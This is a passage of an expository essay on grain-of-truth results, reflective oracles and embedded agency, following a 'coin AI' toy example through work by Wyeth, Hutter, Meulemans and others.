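$$\xi(x)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x)\ \ge\ w_\mu\,\mu(x).$$

If $\mu$ started with a weight of one in a thousand, the AI never gives the actual history less than a thousandth of the probability that $\mu$ gives it. This limit applies to the whole history, however long, so the AI's predictions must eventually become nearly as good as $\mu$'s. The condition that the truth has some positive weight is called a *grain of truth*.

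The guard defeated the coin AI because the AI's hypotheses contained no grain of truth. A grain of truth is hard to provide when the other agent is learning too. Meulemans and colleagues explain that adding the missing strategy may not be enough, because the guard's best strategy depends on what it expects from the AI. If we add the guard's strategy to the AI's hypotheses, the AI's best strategy may change. We then have to add the AI's new strategy to the guard's hypotheses, which may change the guard's best strategy again. We need a set of hypotheses that already contains the best strategies of agents who reason with that set.

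AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power, considers every computable environment. But AIXI itself isn't computable, so its hypotheses don't include a world with a second AIXI.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of a set of strategies that contains a grain of truth. Two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each considers only strategies of the form "cooperate until round $t$, then defect forever, and defect sooner if anyone else does". Whatever weights a player gives these strategies, a best response has the same form. However, the set leaves out almost all other strategies.

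### Agents as ordinary programs

Reflective oracles make a much larger set possible. They are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that use the same device. A program can ask the oracle whether program $T$ outputs 1 on input $x$ with probability greater than $p$. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than $p$, answers no if it is smaller, and may answer at random if it is exactly $p$.

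Random answers prevent a contradiction. Suppose $T$ asks the oracle whether $T$ will output 1 with a probability greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes would make $T$ always output 0, and always answering no would make it always output 1, so the oracle would be wrong either way. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, $T$ outputs 1 with a probability of exactly ½, which is the case where random answers are allowed.

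With this device, an agent that makes the best possible choice is an ordinary program. Suppose the coin AI gives the left hatch a value of $V_L$ and the right hatch a value of $V_R$, both between 0 and 1. It can write a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\,(1+V_L-V_R)$$

and ask the oracle whether this is greater than ½. The answer is yes if the left hatch is better and no if the right one is. If they are equally good, the oracle may choose at random. The whole procedure is a program that consults the oracle, so it appears in a list of all such programs, alongside programs that describe thermostats and falling stones. Nothing in the list marks it as an agent.

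Wyeth and colleagues use this list to solve the grain-of-truth problem, which the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993. They construct a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses of players who reason about that set, and they prove that a weighted mixture covering the whole set can belong to it. If players who use such a mixture as their beliefs repeat a known game forever and see each other's actions, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain by changing strategy alone. In the game with the hatches, if both sides care almost entirely about the current night, each ends up choosing left about half the time and right the other half. The AI then gets about half its coins through, compared with none when it relied on counting.

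Wyeth and colleagues also have a result for players who don't know the game and may not even know that other players exist. These players use Thompson sampling, which means they pick a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, act on it for a while, and then pick again. For any computable game, the probability that each player's strategy is close to a best response approaches 1. The players' beliefs needn't distinguish an opponent from any other part of the environment.

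These theorems assume that all the players share one reflective oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for people. They suggest the assumption may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. They also prove that some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, meaning that a computer can keep revising its guess at each answer and will eventually settle on the right one. But in general we can't tell when the guesses have settled, so the coin AI can't use this method yet.

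The equilibrium also depends on exact ties. In the game with the hatches, a player who maximises expected reward randomises only if both hatches have exactly the same value. Earlier work proved that tiny random changes to the rewards would break such ties and destroy the equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this result because their rewards are computable, which rules out arbitrary changes of that kind. Their oracle also has some freedom in assigning probabilities to programs that never finish, so it can make the two values exactly equal.

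### Predicting oneself along with the world

The players described by Wyeth and colleagues can treat their opponents as part of the environment while still keeping their own choices separate. The embedded agents described by Meulemans and colleagues go further by considering programs, called universes, that produce both the agent's actions and its observations. When the agent acts, it updates its beliefs about which universe it is in, just as it does when it observes something.

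We can see the effect in the game between copies. Suppose mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points and mutual defection earns each 1, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with nothing. The coin AI gives probability $\alpha$ to the hypothesis that the other player runs the same program and will make the same choice. Otherwise, it expects the other player to cooperate half the time. If the AI's own choice doesn't change $\alpha$, the expected points are

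$$\begin{aligned}\text{cooperate: }&\ 3\big[\alpha+\tfrac12(1-\alpha)\big]=1.5+1.5\alpha,\\ \text{defect: }&\ \tfrac52(1-\alpha)+\big[\alpha+\tfrac12(1-\alpha)\big]=3-2\alpha.\end{aligned}$$

The AI cooperates if $\alpha$ is greater than 3/7, or about 43 percent. It doesn't need to decide whether the other player is "the same agent".

The AI doesn't need the idea of another player. Meulemans and colleagues point out that an ordinary agent, which treats its choice as separate from the world, could believe that its environment simply copies whatever it does. It would then calculate the same expected points and make the same choice as an agent that believes the other player runs the same program. The belief about copying is wrong about the causes, because the other player makes its own decision, but nothing either agent observes in the game would contradict it. An agent that favours simple universes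 does have a reason to give weight to the possibility that the other player is similar, because a universe that runs one program twice has a shorter description than one that runs two unrelated programs. The assumption that the environment copies the agent is harder to justify.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that if an agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth about the universe, its predictions of both its observations and its own actions converge to the truth. If several such agents interact, each eventually does what is best according to its own beliefs, and what they observe comes to agree with those beliefs. This guarantee is limited, because Meulemans and colleagues also prove that *any* set of deterministic strategies meets a similar standard if the agents have suitable beliefs. For example, if the coin AI is wrongly convinced that the third lever causes a catastrophe, it never pulls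 that lever and so never discovers its mistake.

They give two constructions that provide the grain of truth. One adapts reflective oracles. The other is a new device, which they prove exists, that answers questions about the mixture's own predictions. It leaves out the probability of programs that never finish, whereas a reflective oracle has to assign that probability somewhere. But it requires all the agents to start with the same weights, and they can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

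Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, gives an example of how an agent can benefit from predicting its own actions. A robot cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it will misbehave there. But such an agent may also trust itself too little. Wyeth describes an agent that swims excellently and wants to reach another island, but never jumps in because it isn't sure that it will choose to swim once it is in the water. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough trust in itself would act almost optimally, but later marked the proof as broken.

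Wyeth also compares an agent that has separate models of itself and the world with one that has a single joint model. If both use the same reflective oracle, each assigns any history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other assigns it. By the argument for the grain of truth, each can therefore learn what the other can. This means that an agent that starts out treating itself as a special category of one, separate from the world, can approximately learn from evidence that it is part of the world, which AIXI could never do.

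### Where the concept comes back

None of these predictors needs a list of agents, but their designers relied on the concept of an agent when choosing the hypotheses. Programs without an oracle could already describe every computable thermostat and guard. Researchers added the oracle to include other reasoners as powerful as the predictor. The larger set of hypotheses only lets the AI discover such reasoners if they exist. It doesn't determine how the AI treats them, as a label in a decision rule would.

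The embedded agents also keep some of the division between an agent and its world. Each universe produces a sequence of actions and observations, and the designer specifies which symbols are the agent's actions. The agent can learn that radiation interferes with those actions, or that another machine will make the same choice, but it doesn't have to discover which events in the world are its actions.

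The theorems also have little bearing on the programmers of Deep Blue, who had limited time and computing power. A predictor with a reflective oracle could predict Deep Blue's moves from its program, so it wouldn't need to know that Deep Blue was trying to win. Such a predictor resembles Dennett's Martians, who can follow every particle and so don't need to attribute beliefs to anyone. The coin AI can't predict this way and has to choose a manageable number of hypotheses. If none of them describes a planner, a guard that plans can beat it every night.

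For an AI with limited resources, something like the concept of an agent is therefore very useful, and perhaps indispensable when it faces a better planner. But the AI could acquire the concept by looking for short descriptions that predict well, since "it picks whatever move is most likely to win" is much shorter than a list of moves. Meulemans and colleagues see their agents as an idealised version of current AI agents built on foundation models, which also learn to predict actions and observations together. A designer can also supply goal-based hypotheses from the start, as Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi do, but needn't adopt their assumption that one agent can't directly read or change another. The coin AI could then predict the guard from the guard's goal on most nights, and still open the guard's case when it could learn more by reading the program.
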